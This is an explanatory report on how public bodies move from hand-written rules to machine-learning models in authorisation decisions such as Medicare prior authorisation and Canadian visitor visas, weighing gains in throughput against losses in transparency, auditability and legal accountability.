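# From written rules to machine learning in safety-critical authorisation decisions: gains in scale and losses in transparency

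## Rules, learned models and what it means for a decision to be opaque

An authorisation system is the people, procedures and software that a public body, or a firm acting for it, uses to grant or refuse an applicant a permission, payment or service. Visa offices, benefit agencies and public health insurers all run such systems. The work is called safety-critical administration when an error can deprive someone of health, life, liberty or livelihood. Much of the software in these offices follows hand-written rules, meaning that people wrote the decision logic and programmers coded it. Many offices now supplement or replace these rules with learned models, whose decision logic a machine-learning method derives from past cases. Learned models can sort very large numbers of applications and pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but some are so complicated that even their builders cannot follow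 the logic by reading it. Computer scientists, lawyers and scholars of public administration disagree about how much an office gains from the change, and about how much harder it becomes for applicants, courts and the public to check what the office does.

### Treatment, travel and food

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments, a procedure known as prior authorisation. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, began testing a version in six states in January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigns one technology company to each state. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company uses "enhanced technology" and clinicians to compare each request with Medicare's written coverage criteria, and normally answers within three days. Before the company declines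 a request, a clinician must review the file and confirm that the request fails the criteria. The doctor then receives a letter explaining the decision in detail, and may resubmit the request any number of times.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to approve some electronic travel authorizations from start to finish, using only rules that officers wrote, according to its *Uses of technology across the department*. For visitor visa applications from overseas, the department adds rules that it derived from data, but the software approves only the eligibility part of routine applications. An officer assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. The European Union has planned a similar division of labour for ETIAS, a travel permit for visitors who need no visa. As the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund explains in Verfassungsblog's *Frontex and 'Algorithmic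 Discretion' (Part I)* (2022), an application that produces no "hit" in the automated screening would be approved automatically, while a hit would send it to human staff. ETIAS is not operating, because the EU postponed it indefinitely in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration screens imported food in a comparable way, using a system called PREDICT. In a privacy assessment, FDA (2026) describes it as a rules engine that estimates the risk of each product line. The system releases lines of relatively low risk without further review and sends the others to a human reviewer. The applicant is an importer, but the health risk falls on consumers, who take no part in the procedure.

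In each of these systems, software can help clear the easy cases, and people deal with the rest. A *flag* is a system's signal that a case should not be approved automatically. It need not mean suspicion. FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* uses the word for entries with incomplete or inaccurate data as well as for risky products.

A flag sends a request to a reviewer, who may still approve it, so a mistaken flag does not always lead to a mistaken refusal. An office makes a *wrongful refusal* when it refuses someone who meets the legal test, and a *wrongful approval* when it approves someone who does not. Suppose an office receives 100,000 treatment requests a year, of which 5,000 fail the legal test. Its software flags 12,000 requests, including 4,000 of the 5,000 that fail. The other 1,000 failing requests are not flagged and become wrongful approvals. The remaining 8,000 flagged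 requests are for patients who qualify. If reviewers mistakenly refuse one in ten of these, the office makes 800 wrongful refusals, and the other 7,200 patients wait longer than they would have without the flag.

Software that never refuses anybody can still contribute to wrongful refusals, because it selects who has to face a reviewer. The role of such software is disputed in Canada. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a 2025 briefing note, insists that none of the department's AI tools can make or recommend a refusal. That claim can be true alongside the findings of a study reported in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, which found that automated sorting shaped outcomes well before an officer signed a refusal, in ways that almost nobody outside the department can see.

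### One request, decided in three ways

A patient with back pain asks the invented office to approve a spinal injection. Her file records five months of pain, five weeks of physiotherapy and a scan. The request comes from a small clinic.

Suppose first that the office uses a hand-written rule that approves a request if the pain has lasted at least three months, the patient has completed at least six weeks of physiotherapy and the file contains a scan, and flags it otherwise. The software flags her request. By reading the rule, she learns the exact reason (she is one week short), what would change the result, and that nothing else in her file counted. She can also challenge the rule itself, for instance by asking where the law mentions six weeks. She cannot learn from the text how often the rule goes wrong, because somebody has to count cases to find that out.

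Suppose the office replaces the rule with a points score. An analyst runs a logistic regression on several years of past decisions, a statistical method that gives each fact a weight based on how strongly it was associated with approval. The analyst rounds the weights to whole points, and the office automatically approves any case that scores 7 or more.

| Fact in the file | Points | This patient |
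|---|---|---|
| Scan included | +2 | 2 |
| Each full month of pain, up to four | +1 | 4 |
| Each full two weeks of physiotherapy, up to eight weeks | +1 | 2 |
| Clinic sent fewer than 50 requests last year | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | 6 |

She gets a flag again, and she can again see why. A sixth week of physiotherapy would bring her score to 7. She can also see that she lost two points for the size of her clinic, a deduction that no legislator or official decided on, and that she would have passed without it. Perhaps small clinics really did send weaker requests, or perhaps earlier reviewers distrusted them and the regression reproduced the effect of that distrust. She can't tell which from the score alone, but she can see what to object to.

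The last version is an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the file that ends in an output, here "approve" or "flag". A random forest is a common ensemble of this type. To make the trees differ, the training program grows each one from a different random sample of past cases and considers a random selection of facts at each branch. The office approves automatically when at least 300 trees output "approve", but only 285 do for this patient.

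Each of these trees is about as easy to read as the hand-written rule. But if each contains 30 questions, the whole model contains 15,000, and the result depends on how many trees output each answer. The patient could trace her file through every tree and find 285 paths to approval and 215 to a flag. This would be a complete record of the calculation, but it would not give her a reason she could argue with. She or an expert can experiment by changing the file, for example from five weeks of physiotherapy to six, and running it again. Perhaps 310 trees would now output "approve". That would be useful to her, but another patient, with a longer history of pain or a different clinic, might gain nothing from a sixth week.

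### Five types of system

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government software into five types. It puts two systems in different types only when a technical difference between them changes what people can do, for example whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic. Better accuracy alone does not move a system into another type.

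*Hand-coded systems* apply rules that people wrote in code. The paper's examples are the platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California. In principle, an auditor with access can compare each rule with the statute and trace a case through the program, and an applicant who learns which rule applied can argue that it misstates the law or that the office has her facts wrong. But Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to keep in mind, and that a perfectly legible rule can still discriminate. Their example is a rule that denies a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may catch women on maternity leave. An auditor therefore has to check outcomes as well as the text of the rules.

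*Glass-box systems*, which this report also calls *readable models*, learn their logic from data, but experts can still inspect what they have learned. Examples include the points score above and short decision trees. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and an auditor can see which variables raise a score. If the agency discloses the weights, an applicant can check which facts counted and dispute them, as the patient could with her clinic. However, no official chose the weights, so it is less clear who has to answer for them. The category also has no sharp boundary, since a regression with thousands of variables formally belongs to it but is too large to read in practice.

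*Black-box systems* have learned logic that even experts cannot follow by inspection. Rystrøm and colleagues include deep neural networks and random forests in this category. Auditors have to test these systems from the outside by feeding in cases and comparing outputs, although they can often examine the training data too, because the organisation usually trained the model itself. Applicants can still correct their facts and challenge the result, but to learn the reasons for it they depend on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards and which may not match what the model did. The paper gives an example from private hiring, where Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening system after it penalised references to women's colleges and sports, a bias that nobody could find by looking for a rule because no single rule contained it.

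Practitioners do not always draw the line between transparent and opaque models in the same place. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) draws on interviews with 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, about machine learning in public bodies in five countries. Staff at tax agencies said they often passed over neural networks because they had to explain their systems to colleagues, and many of the models they deployed instead were logistic regressions or random forests. One police contractor had cut 18,000 candidate variables down to eight "because it's important to see how it works", and then built a random forest on the eight. Knowing the eight inputs helps, but it does not show how the model combines them, which is usually what matters to a person who wants to contest a score. The stricter classification, which treats such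 a model as opaque, therefore seems better here.

*General-purpose systems* are black boxes that a developer has trained on a broad task, such as predicting the next piece of text, and that an office then adapts to its own work. Large language models are the main example. An auditor can test the office's application, but needs the outside developer's cooperation to examine the training data or the model. An applicant may receive a fluent written explanation, with no guarantee that it reflects what produced the output. She can still check the stated reasons against her file and the law, which a bare risk score would not allow. An office that relies on a model's general competence can end up giving bad advice, as when New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

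*Agentic systems* are general-purpose systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using other software as they go. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like this. Checking a single output is not enough to audit such a system, so an auditor needs to monitor it while it runs. An applicant also has more difficulty identifying the step at which her case went wrong and the official responsible for it.

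Real systems often mix the types, for example by placing a black-box score inside a hand-coded procedure. Official labels do not always make clear which types a system uses. In its privacy assessment, the FDA answers "No" when asked whether PREDICT uses AI, and its staff manage the rules. Yet the FDA also tells importers that the system uses "automated data mining, pattern discovery", which suggests that some of what goes into the rules comes from data.

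### Where opacity comes from

A decision is opaque to a person who cannot find out how an office reached it. The same system can therefore be clear to its builder and opaque to everyone else. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced opacity in machine learning to secrecy, a lack of expertise, and the complexity of the models themselves.

Secrecy is the organisation's choice, and it affects simple software as much as complicated software. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* states that all the department's decision tools, including the rules it derived by machine learning, follow if-then logic that reviewers can easily understand, and that it does not use black-box technology to decide applications. The department keeps those rules internal to prevent fraud, so visa applicants cannot read them. The FDA likewise withholds PREDICT scores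 from importers and the public.

ETIAS would take this further. *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, a chapter of the EU regulation on the permit, defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling" that compares an applicant's data with "specific risk indicators". It leaves the indicators to a unit inside Frontex, the EU border agency, so a traveller who reads the regulation cannot tell which combination of age, job and home town would produce a hit. When Musco Eklund and other academics asked the responsible agencies how the screening would work, the agencies refused to say, citing public security and the protection of ongoing decision-making.

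Officials usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published system. The analytics lead at one tax agency told Veale that the model's weights might stop being useful if they became public. Another agency withheld individual risk profiles even from its own auditors, in case the profiles guided their investigations. But Veale notes that most of these worries were pre-emptive rather than based on experience with deployed systems. Prison services in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands publish the weights of the logistic regressions they use to predict reoffending, which shows that an office can use machine learning without keeping its models secret.

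A decision can also be opaque because the person it affects lacks the expertise to understand how it was made. Publishing those weights does little for a prisoner who does not know what a logistic regression is, and a hand-written rule is no clearer to most people once a programmer has turned it into code. The remedy is access to someone who can read the weights or the code, such as a lawyer's expert witness or a technically competent ombudsman.

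The third obstacle, complexity, remains even with full disclosure and expert help. If the office published all 500 trees and provided a statistician to help the patient, the two of them would still face 15,000 questions. Durham Police in England, for instance, presented importance scores for the variables in their random forests for predicting reoffending. These scores rank the inputs by how much the model relies on them overall, but a reader cannot use them to work out an individual result by hand, as they can with the published prison weights. To deal with complexity, an office has to choose a simpler model or accept indirect tests of the one it has.

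### Interpretability, auditability and explanation

Interpretability, auditability and explanation are different things, and an office can provide one without the others, though public debate often treats all three as synonyms for transparency. *Interpretability* is a property of the model, the degree to which a competent person can follow its logic by reading it. *Auditability* is the degree to which an outsider can reconstruct and test how the office made its decisions. It depends on records and access at least as much as on the model. An office that logs every input and output of a black box, and lets inspectors run test cases through it, may be easier to audit than one that uses a short list of secret rules and doesn't record which rule it applied. An *explanation* is an account given to a particular person about a particular decision. It can cite facts and legal criteria without describing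 the software.

The Medicare test shows that a system can have some of the three without the rest. The refusal letter explains the decision to the doctor in terms of coverage criteria. If a doctor treats a patient without asking for approval first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS also requires the company to hand over its review log for audit. Neither the duty to explain refusals nor the duty to hand over the log obliges the company to use a model that anyone can read. If the log records only conclusions, an auditor could count the refusals but could not trace how the company arrived at any of them.

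## Why authorisation systems begin with rules and later turn to machine learning

An office that automates its decisions for the first time usually has a statute, some guidelines and a few experienced officials, which is enough to write rules. To train a model, it would also need thousands of past cases recorded in a consistent form. So offices tend to start with hand-written rules and turn to machine learning later, once the rules become hard to maintain or send reviewers more cases than they can handle.

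### Why rules come first

Laws are often already written as rules that are easy to program. Dutch law, for example, sets a fixed fine for exceeding the speed limit by 15 kilometres an hour, and a programmer can turn that into code almost word for word. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a study of how computers changed large Dutch agencies, points out that law with this if/then structure is much easier to automate than law that only lists the interests an official must weigh. If the law only requires an official to strike a fair balance between a builder's plans and a neighbour's privacy, a programmer has very little to code.

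Rules can also be used before there are any past cases to learn from. A machine learning model needs *labelled cases*, which are past files that each record the outcome the model should predict. A new permit such as ETIAS has no past applications, and an emergency programme has to start before they accumulate. Under Canada's temporary authorization for emergency travel from Ukraine, IRCC fully automated some approvals using only rules that officers had written.

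Officials can approve written rules line by line. In the invented office, a doctor can judge whether six weeks of physiotherapy is a sensible minimum before a spinal injection, a lawyer can check whether the statute permits that minimum, and each can sign off on the part they checked. Nobody can review the 500-tree ensemble this way because no line in it sets a minimum for physiotherapy, so a manager who approves it has to rely on test results.

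Rules also treat like cases alike, which officials using their own judgement did not always do. For decades, the Dutch officials who awarded student grants had wide discretion. Bovens and Zouridis report that a woman could receive less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and that one head of department, who saw a student arrive by car, decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A coded rule gives two students with the same recorded facts the same grant. It also ignores anything the form leaves out, which protects the student with the car but may harm one with an unusual hardship.

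### How discretion moved from officers to designers

In the mid-1960s the grants office began using computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because a computer could print a standard decision only if officials sorted cases into standard categories, which required the same information about every student. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that form processors replaced the officials, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the computer's decision.

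Bovens and Zouridis describe this as a move from a *street-level bureaucracy*, where officials deal with citizens directly and have real discretion, to a *screen-level bureaucracy*, where they mostly enter data and the software does the assessing. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, the software handles routine cases alone, while staff maintain it, answer questions and deal with objections. The handling of Dutch traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence, computers issued the fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

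Statutes contain vague terms that a computer cannot apply until a person defines them, so Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed from officials to software designers. In the student grants system, designers coded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. A designer's misreading affects every student the rule covers, not just those whose files a single official handles. However, the court had a definite interpretation that it could reject.

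In the follow-up paper *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) included data analysts among the people who hold this power. Analysts at the Dutch tax authorities look for patterns that suggest fraud or honest mistakes, and their findings affect which returns get a closer look. Ministers and senior managers formally approve any new use of this work. But an analyst who trains a model has already chosen which past cases to use, which facts to include and the confidence score required for approval. These choices are less visible than a definition in a rulebook, and a manager may not realise there was a choice to make.

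### Where rules run out

A large caseload is a reason to write rules, and Bovens and Zouridis list it among the conditions that favour automation. Rules can handle very large caseloads when the law is clear. According to Zouridis and colleagues, Dutch computers decide about 90% of 11 million tax returns a year by applying fixed calculations. The difficulty is the remaining returns, about 1.1 million, whose number grows with the caseload unless somebody improves the rules. The tax authorities used hand-written fraud-risk rules to select these returns for manual handling. They announced that data analysis would replace those rules, while the tax calculation stayed the same.

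Exceptions also cause trouble when more than one applies to the same patient. Suppose the invented office waives physiotherapy for patients whose legs are getting weaker, and requires a specialist's opinion for patients who have had back surgery. Someone then has to decide what happens to a patient with both. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations, so *n* conditions give 2^*n* combinations, which is 8 for three conditions, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty.

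The office doesn't need a separate rule for every combination, because many conditions work independently. A missing scan can lead to a flag whatever else is in the file. But nobody can tell which combinations will cause problems without checking them, and a change meant for one group of patients may unintentionally alter the result for another. The safe response is to flag anything unusual, which hands the work back to reviewers. Zouridis and colleagues found that the computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Civil servants dealt with most cases with an international aspect, such as a child born abroad, partly because coding the law for these cases was too complicated or expensive.

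A learned model only partly solves this problem. Twenty conditions allow about a million combinations. An office that receives 100,000 requests a year will see less than a tenth of them in that time, and in practice far fewer, because many patients are alike. For the rest, the model extrapolates from patients who are similar in some respects. The office does not have to write down every exception, and this may work well for most people, but the results are likely to be least reliable for patients with the rarest combinations of facts.

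Applicants also learn the thresholds. Once doctors know that the office wants six weeks of physiotherapy, more requests will report six weeks. Some patients will have done the extra week, as the office intended, and some doctors will have rounded up, but the office cannot tell which from the files. Applicants also try to guess secret thresholds. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found Canadian visa applicants on Reddit trying to work out how much money in the bank would satisfy an officer. An office can respond with a model that combines many facts, so that no single number settles the case, and retrain it as behaviour changes. It can also search for new patterns of abuse, as IRCC has done since 2023. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes a tool that learns risk patterns from cases in which officers confirmed misuse and identifies incoming applications that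 may need further checks. How often applicants game a published rule is uncertain, since most of the worries that officials described to Veale were pre-emptive.

Keyword rules also handle prose poorly. A doctor might write that a patient "could not tolerate the exercises", which may be a good reason to waive physiotherapy, or that there is "no sign of weakness", which a simple search for "weakness" would get backwards. Language models handle such sentences much better, but they are black boxes, so an office has to decide where it will accept one. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that the department uses AI to sort about 4 million emails a year by topic. The department accepts black-box technology for sorting messages, but not for decisions.

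Meanwhile, the rule-based system produces the labelled cases that the office lacked at the start, because each form stores the same facts in the same fields and each reviewer's decision adds an outcome. After a few years, the office can train a model without collecting much new data. However, the labels record what reviewers decided, which may differ from what the law required. In a brief to Canada's Parliament, Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, called it particularly troubling that the visa software relies on past decisions, some of which may have been biased. Automation also reduces the number of new cases with human labels, because reviewers don't judge the requests that software approves on its own. Unless the office keeps sending some of these requests to people, later models will partly learn from the output of earlier ones.

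### What reviewing costs in the worked case

Suppose the invented office receives 100,000 requests a year and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each. Suppose also that hand-written rules would flag 17,250 requests and approve the rest, and that a learned model would flag 8,750. The workload is the number of requests reviewed multiplied by 20 minutes.

| How the office works | Files that reach a reviewer | Reviewing hours a year |
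|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every file | 100,000 | about 33,300 |
| Hand-written rules | 17,250 | 5,750 |
| Learned model | 8,750 | about 2,900 |

If a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs about 21 reviewers to read everything, fewer than four with the rules and fewer than two with the model. On these numbers, the rules account for about nine-tenths of the total saving, so an office that still does everything by hand could get most of the benefit without machine learning.

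The model makes more difference to applicants, because 8,500 fewer of them have to wait for a reviewer. If requests doubled and the model flagged the same share, reviewers would receive 17,500 files, about as many as the rules send them at the current volume. Alternatively, if requests stayed at the current volume, the office could keep the staff it needed under the rules and spend 39 minutes on each flagged file instead of 20.

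The hours do not include building, testing or monitoring either system. They also depend on how accurately each system flags requests, since a model could cut the workload just by approving more requests that fail the legal test.

### Canada's visitor visas

Canada began using machine learning on visitor visas, officially called temporary resident visas, because applications were rising. The legal test is also hard to write as rules. Applicants must establish that they will leave Canada by the end of their authorised stay, so officers have to predict whether they will, and no statute can list every fact that bears on that prediction. But the immigration department had a large stock of earlier decisions in which officers had made such predictions.

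According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), senior managers approved a plan in 2017 to have AI models generate "if-then" rules for temporary resident visa applications. For *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, Nalbandian (2021) interviewed public servants about why the department started with visitor visas. These applications were relatively simple, the need was pressing, and online applications from China and India supplied plenty of structured data. Those two countries accounted for about 33% of applications in 2012 and 52% in 2018. The department also considered the stakes lower than in permanent immigration, although Nalbandian notes that someone trying to visit a dying relative would disagree.

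The system has two sets of rules. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on internal documents the department released, explains that the department's Beijing office wrote the "officer rules" for Chinese applications, using statistics and historical data. Analysts then produced the "model rules" by running a statistics program on past applications. The program tried millions of combinations of facts about applicants to find those that consistently went with approval or refusal. It arranged the results as a decision tree, in which every path from the top to a final branch is one if-then rule. The real rules are secret, but an invented one might approve the eligibility of anyone who visited Canada in the past ten years, left on time and has a steady job. Nalbandian reports that the team built hundreds of models from applications dating from 2015 to 2017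 before choosing one.

An application then goes through these steps:

1. The software applies the officer rules. If they reveal a complication, such as a possible criminal record or a child travelling alone who needs a consent letter, the file goes to an officer for a full review.
2. The model rules sort the other files into three tiers. In Tier 1, the simplest, the software approves eligibility. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer decides it.
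3. An officer checks every applicant's admissibility, which covers matters such as security and criminality, and makes the final decision. Officers do not normally reopen a Tier 1 eligibility approval unless they come across information that affects it.

The department told New Canadian Media that its automated tools are "primarily rules-based". That describes their form fairly, but omits that no officer had to have a reason for the machine-derived rules. People check these rules before use. Nalbandian reports that a director general formally approved the officer rules and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issued, so that a named official would be responsible. Applicants cannot read the rules and often cannot tell whether software sorted their file.

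Officers can't see the rules either, nor the system's analysis of a file. According to Das and colleagues, who studied the department's documents, this keeps the software from directly influencing the officers' judgement. It also allows a blind test. Every day the department gave officers 10% of the Tier 1 files without telling them that the software had already approved eligibility, and up to February 2020 the officers agreed with the software 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the software rarely approved people whom officers would have found ineligible. But high agreement was likely because the department had designed Tier 1 to contain the easiest files, and the test didn't measure how many equally straightforward applicants had ended up in the slower tiers.

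After the trial in 2017, the department introduced the system for China and India in 2018. By January 2022 it had helped process more than 1 million applications. The department then updated both models and, according to IRCC, added a third for all other countries. According to the department's AI strategy, more than 7 million applications across its programmes have been assessed in this way. The visitor visa programme remains very large. *Canada Visitor Visa Approvals Jump In 2026, But Not For Everyone* (Singh, 2026) reports 816,745 approvals in the first eight months of 2026.

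Canada still uses only officer-written rules for some decisions, such as approving eligibility for routine work permit extensions, although the department has extended machine-derived rules to applications from spouses and partners. An office can evidently move from written rules to machine learning one programme at a time.

### The peer review and the choice of a simpler model

Before the launch in 2018, the department asked the National Research Council, a federal research agency, to review its method. Das and colleagues report that the reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency and called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". The reviewers also examined the relatively small share of refusals among the cases, a common difficulty with this sort of data. In the invented office, where 5% of requests fail the legal test, a model that approved everybody would be right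 95% of the time but would find none of the failures. One remedy is under-sampling, in which analysts leave some of the approved cases out of the training data so that the refused ones carry more weight.

The reviewers recommended experiments with more complex models, such as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two groups of cases by fitting a boundary between them. The department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. A person who had worked on the system told Nalbandian that the black-box version had not performed much better anyway. If so, the department gave up little by keeping the decision trees, but this is one person's account, without figures. Even a small gain can matter at this scale, since one percentage point of a million applications is 10,000 people.

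The department objects more broadly to systems that change themselves, which its AI strategy describes as generally unsuitable for administrative decisions because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce. The government told Parliament that the department's systems do not learn automatically (openparliament.ca, 2024). Staff can still retrain a model and check the new rules before using them, and the National Research Council endorsed doing so every three months.

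It is unclear how much reassurance the review offers. Nalbandian points out that the National Research Council is part of the Canadian government, and recommends a review by an outside body with no stake in the project. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) comes with a notice that the 2018 review does not cover everything in the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which followed in 2019. The review also predates the third model, which covers all countries other than China and India, by more than three years.

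The Directive requires departments to complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire that determines which safeguards they must adopt. The assessment rated the visa system level 2 out of 4, meaning moderate and reversible effects. The department reported "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because the software can approve applications but never refuse them. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer. The form therefore records that the department tests for bias and keeps audit trails, but contains little about which facts the model uses or what counts as a complex case.

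### What the 87% figure measures

In a public notice announcing the expansion, IRCC (2022) stated that routine files "can be assessed 87% faster using the system". Three weeks later, the department qualified this figure for a parliamentary committee. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the 87% applies only to assessing routine files for eligibility, not to the admissibility check, the final decision or complex files.

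Suppose, for illustration, that an officer spends 20 minutes on a routine file, half of it on eligibility, and the system cuts that half by 87%. The file now takes 11.3 minutes, a saving of 43.5%. If only a third of files are routine and the others take as long as before, the average saving across the caseload is 14.5%. The phrase "87% faster" could also mean 1.87 times the speed, rather than 87% less time as assumed here, which would cut the time by only 47%. Neither document explains which the department meant or how it measured the difference.

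The figure also does not measure how long applicants wait. An officer may finish a file in minutes after it has spent months in a queue, and the department claims only that "some applicants" receive decisions sooner. The figure does not measure accuracy either, since software can make wrong approvals as quickly as correct ones.

The 87% figure is least informative about machine learning itself, because the department seems to have compared the system with officers assessing eligibility by hand. The figure therefore combines the benefit of automating the step with any extra benefit from deriving rules from data. Officer-written rules like those for work permit extensions might have produced much of the same speedup. To separate the two effects, the department would have to run both kinds of rules on the same visitor visa applications and compare how many each could safely approve.

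## The case for keeping decisions in written rules

Even if such a comparison favoured the machine-derived rules, some lawyers and computer scientists would still want officials to write the rules themselves. Their case rests on the principle of administrative law that officials have only the powers the law gives them, so they may refuse an applicant only on a ground that the law provides. That ground must exist before the application arrives. Ideally the office publishes it, so that applicants know in advance what they have to show, but at the very least a court must be able to read and examine it afterwards.

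If the patient who wants a spinal injection convinces a judge that the office cannot legally require six weeks of physiotherapy, the office has to drop the requirement for everybody. In the 500-tree ensemble, the only requirement a judge could strike down is the 300-tree threshold the office chose.

Supporters of learned models can answer that the software only flags a request, and that a reviewer must still cite a legal ground to refuse it. But a flag causes delay and creates a risk of wrongful refusal, so on the strict view the office needs a reason for the flag too.

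### How coding can change a rule

The American law professor Danielle Citron applied this principle to government software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). US agencies traditionally act in two ways, each with its own safeguards. When an agency decides about one person, that person has a right to notice and a hearing. When it makes a rule for many people, the public can comment on the draft, which partly makes up for people being unable to reopen the policy at their own hearings. Citron argued that software does both jobs at once and escapes both sets of safeguards. It decides individual cases by applying the policy as programmers coded it, which may differ from the policy the public saw.

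Programmers can change a policy without meaning to. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, few programmers know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are the easiest to code. Citron gives the example of a US law that limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The law had six exceptions, which referred to further layers of exceptions. A programmer might code the three-month limit but leave out the exceptions, and the benefits office would then enforce a rule that no legislature had passed. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007.

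A hearing may not correct this. US courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Hiring an expert to decipher benefits software is expensive in the first case, but the work also helps everyone the error would affect later. A judge considering one claimant's food stamps will probably decide that the expert is not worth the money. Citron also found that the systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and law behind each step, so a claimant could not tell whether the error was in her facts or in the program's version of the law.

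Most of Citron's evidence comes from hand-coded systems, so it counts against the view that rules are accountable simply because people wrote them. It supports the stricter view that an office must also keep its code faithful to the published rule and record which rule it applied in each case. Yet Colorado's errors could be counted only because there was a legal text to compare the code with, and a model that learned from past decisions has no such source text.

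### Predicting what a person will do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to one use of learned models. It defines *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because that model copies past judgements.

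An invented example illustrates the problem. A state abolishes its minimum driving age and gives a licence to anyone who passes a driving test, provided that a model predicts a low enough risk of an accident in the next year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood are strong predictors, so poorer teenagers are refused more often, and some families move house to improve their scores. The developers trained the model on speeding violations because accidents were too rare, and their data included nobody under 16. Parents cannot plan because they do not know when a child will qualify. Teenagers who are refused a licence can appeal, but they get no explanation to argue against.

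A minimum driving age is also a prediction, though a crude one, because it turns away careful 15-year-olds and admits reckless 17-year-olds. However, everyone knows years ahead when they will qualify, and the state does not tell any particular teenager that he is likely to crash. How much these advantages matter depends on how many accidents the model would prevent. Because Wang and colleagues wrote their example so that the safety gains fade, it illustrates their objections but does not prove them.

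For evidence, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications that might fit their definition, and examined eight of the most consequential. Several of their objections bear directly on authorisation systems:

- A correct prediction may still lead to a bad decision. If a court sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
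- Developers often have to predict a stand-in for what they care about. ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients for a high-risk health programme, predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. People with poor access to care can be very ill and still cost little.
- The people a model scores may differ from the people in its training data. Wang and colleagues point to a pre-trial risk tool used in some places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, which led courts to detain too many people.
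- A serious right of appeal takes staff time, which eats into the savings that justified the model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why theirs avoids these flaws. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they instead claim that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms".

The main opposing view comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who hold that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because carrying one has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this, which is a strong claim to draw from a review centred on eight systems they chose for their importance. Some of their objections to predictive systems also apply to hand-written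 rules. A rule that requires six weeks of physiotherapy, for example, uses it as a stand-in for medical need, and doctors can adjust their paperwork to fit the rule.

The argument also covers fewer authorisation systems than it might seem to. Canada's visitor visa model learned from officers' past decisions, so by this definition it automates judgement. Wang and colleagues think such a model inherits every weakness of human judgement except inconsistency, but their main argument is not about such models. Because Canadian law makes a visa depend on whether the visitor will leave on time, written rules cannot remove the prediction unless Parliament replaces it with a test of present or past facts.

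### The EU ruling on air passengers

The EU's highest court accepted part of the case for written rules in *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres*, decided on 21 June 2022. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing an EU directive on passenger name records, the data airlines hold about each booking. National police units compare these records with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to identify passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court upheld the directive but restricted how governments may use it.

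*Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Janneke Gerards, Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes the European Commission's example of a pre-determined criterion: a passenger on a route commonly used for drug trafficking who bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. In paragraph 194 of its judgment, the Court held that criteria are not pre-determined if they come from a self-learning system that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". If such a system gave cash payments more weight overnight because of last week's arrests, today's passengers would be assessed using a weighting that no official had set.

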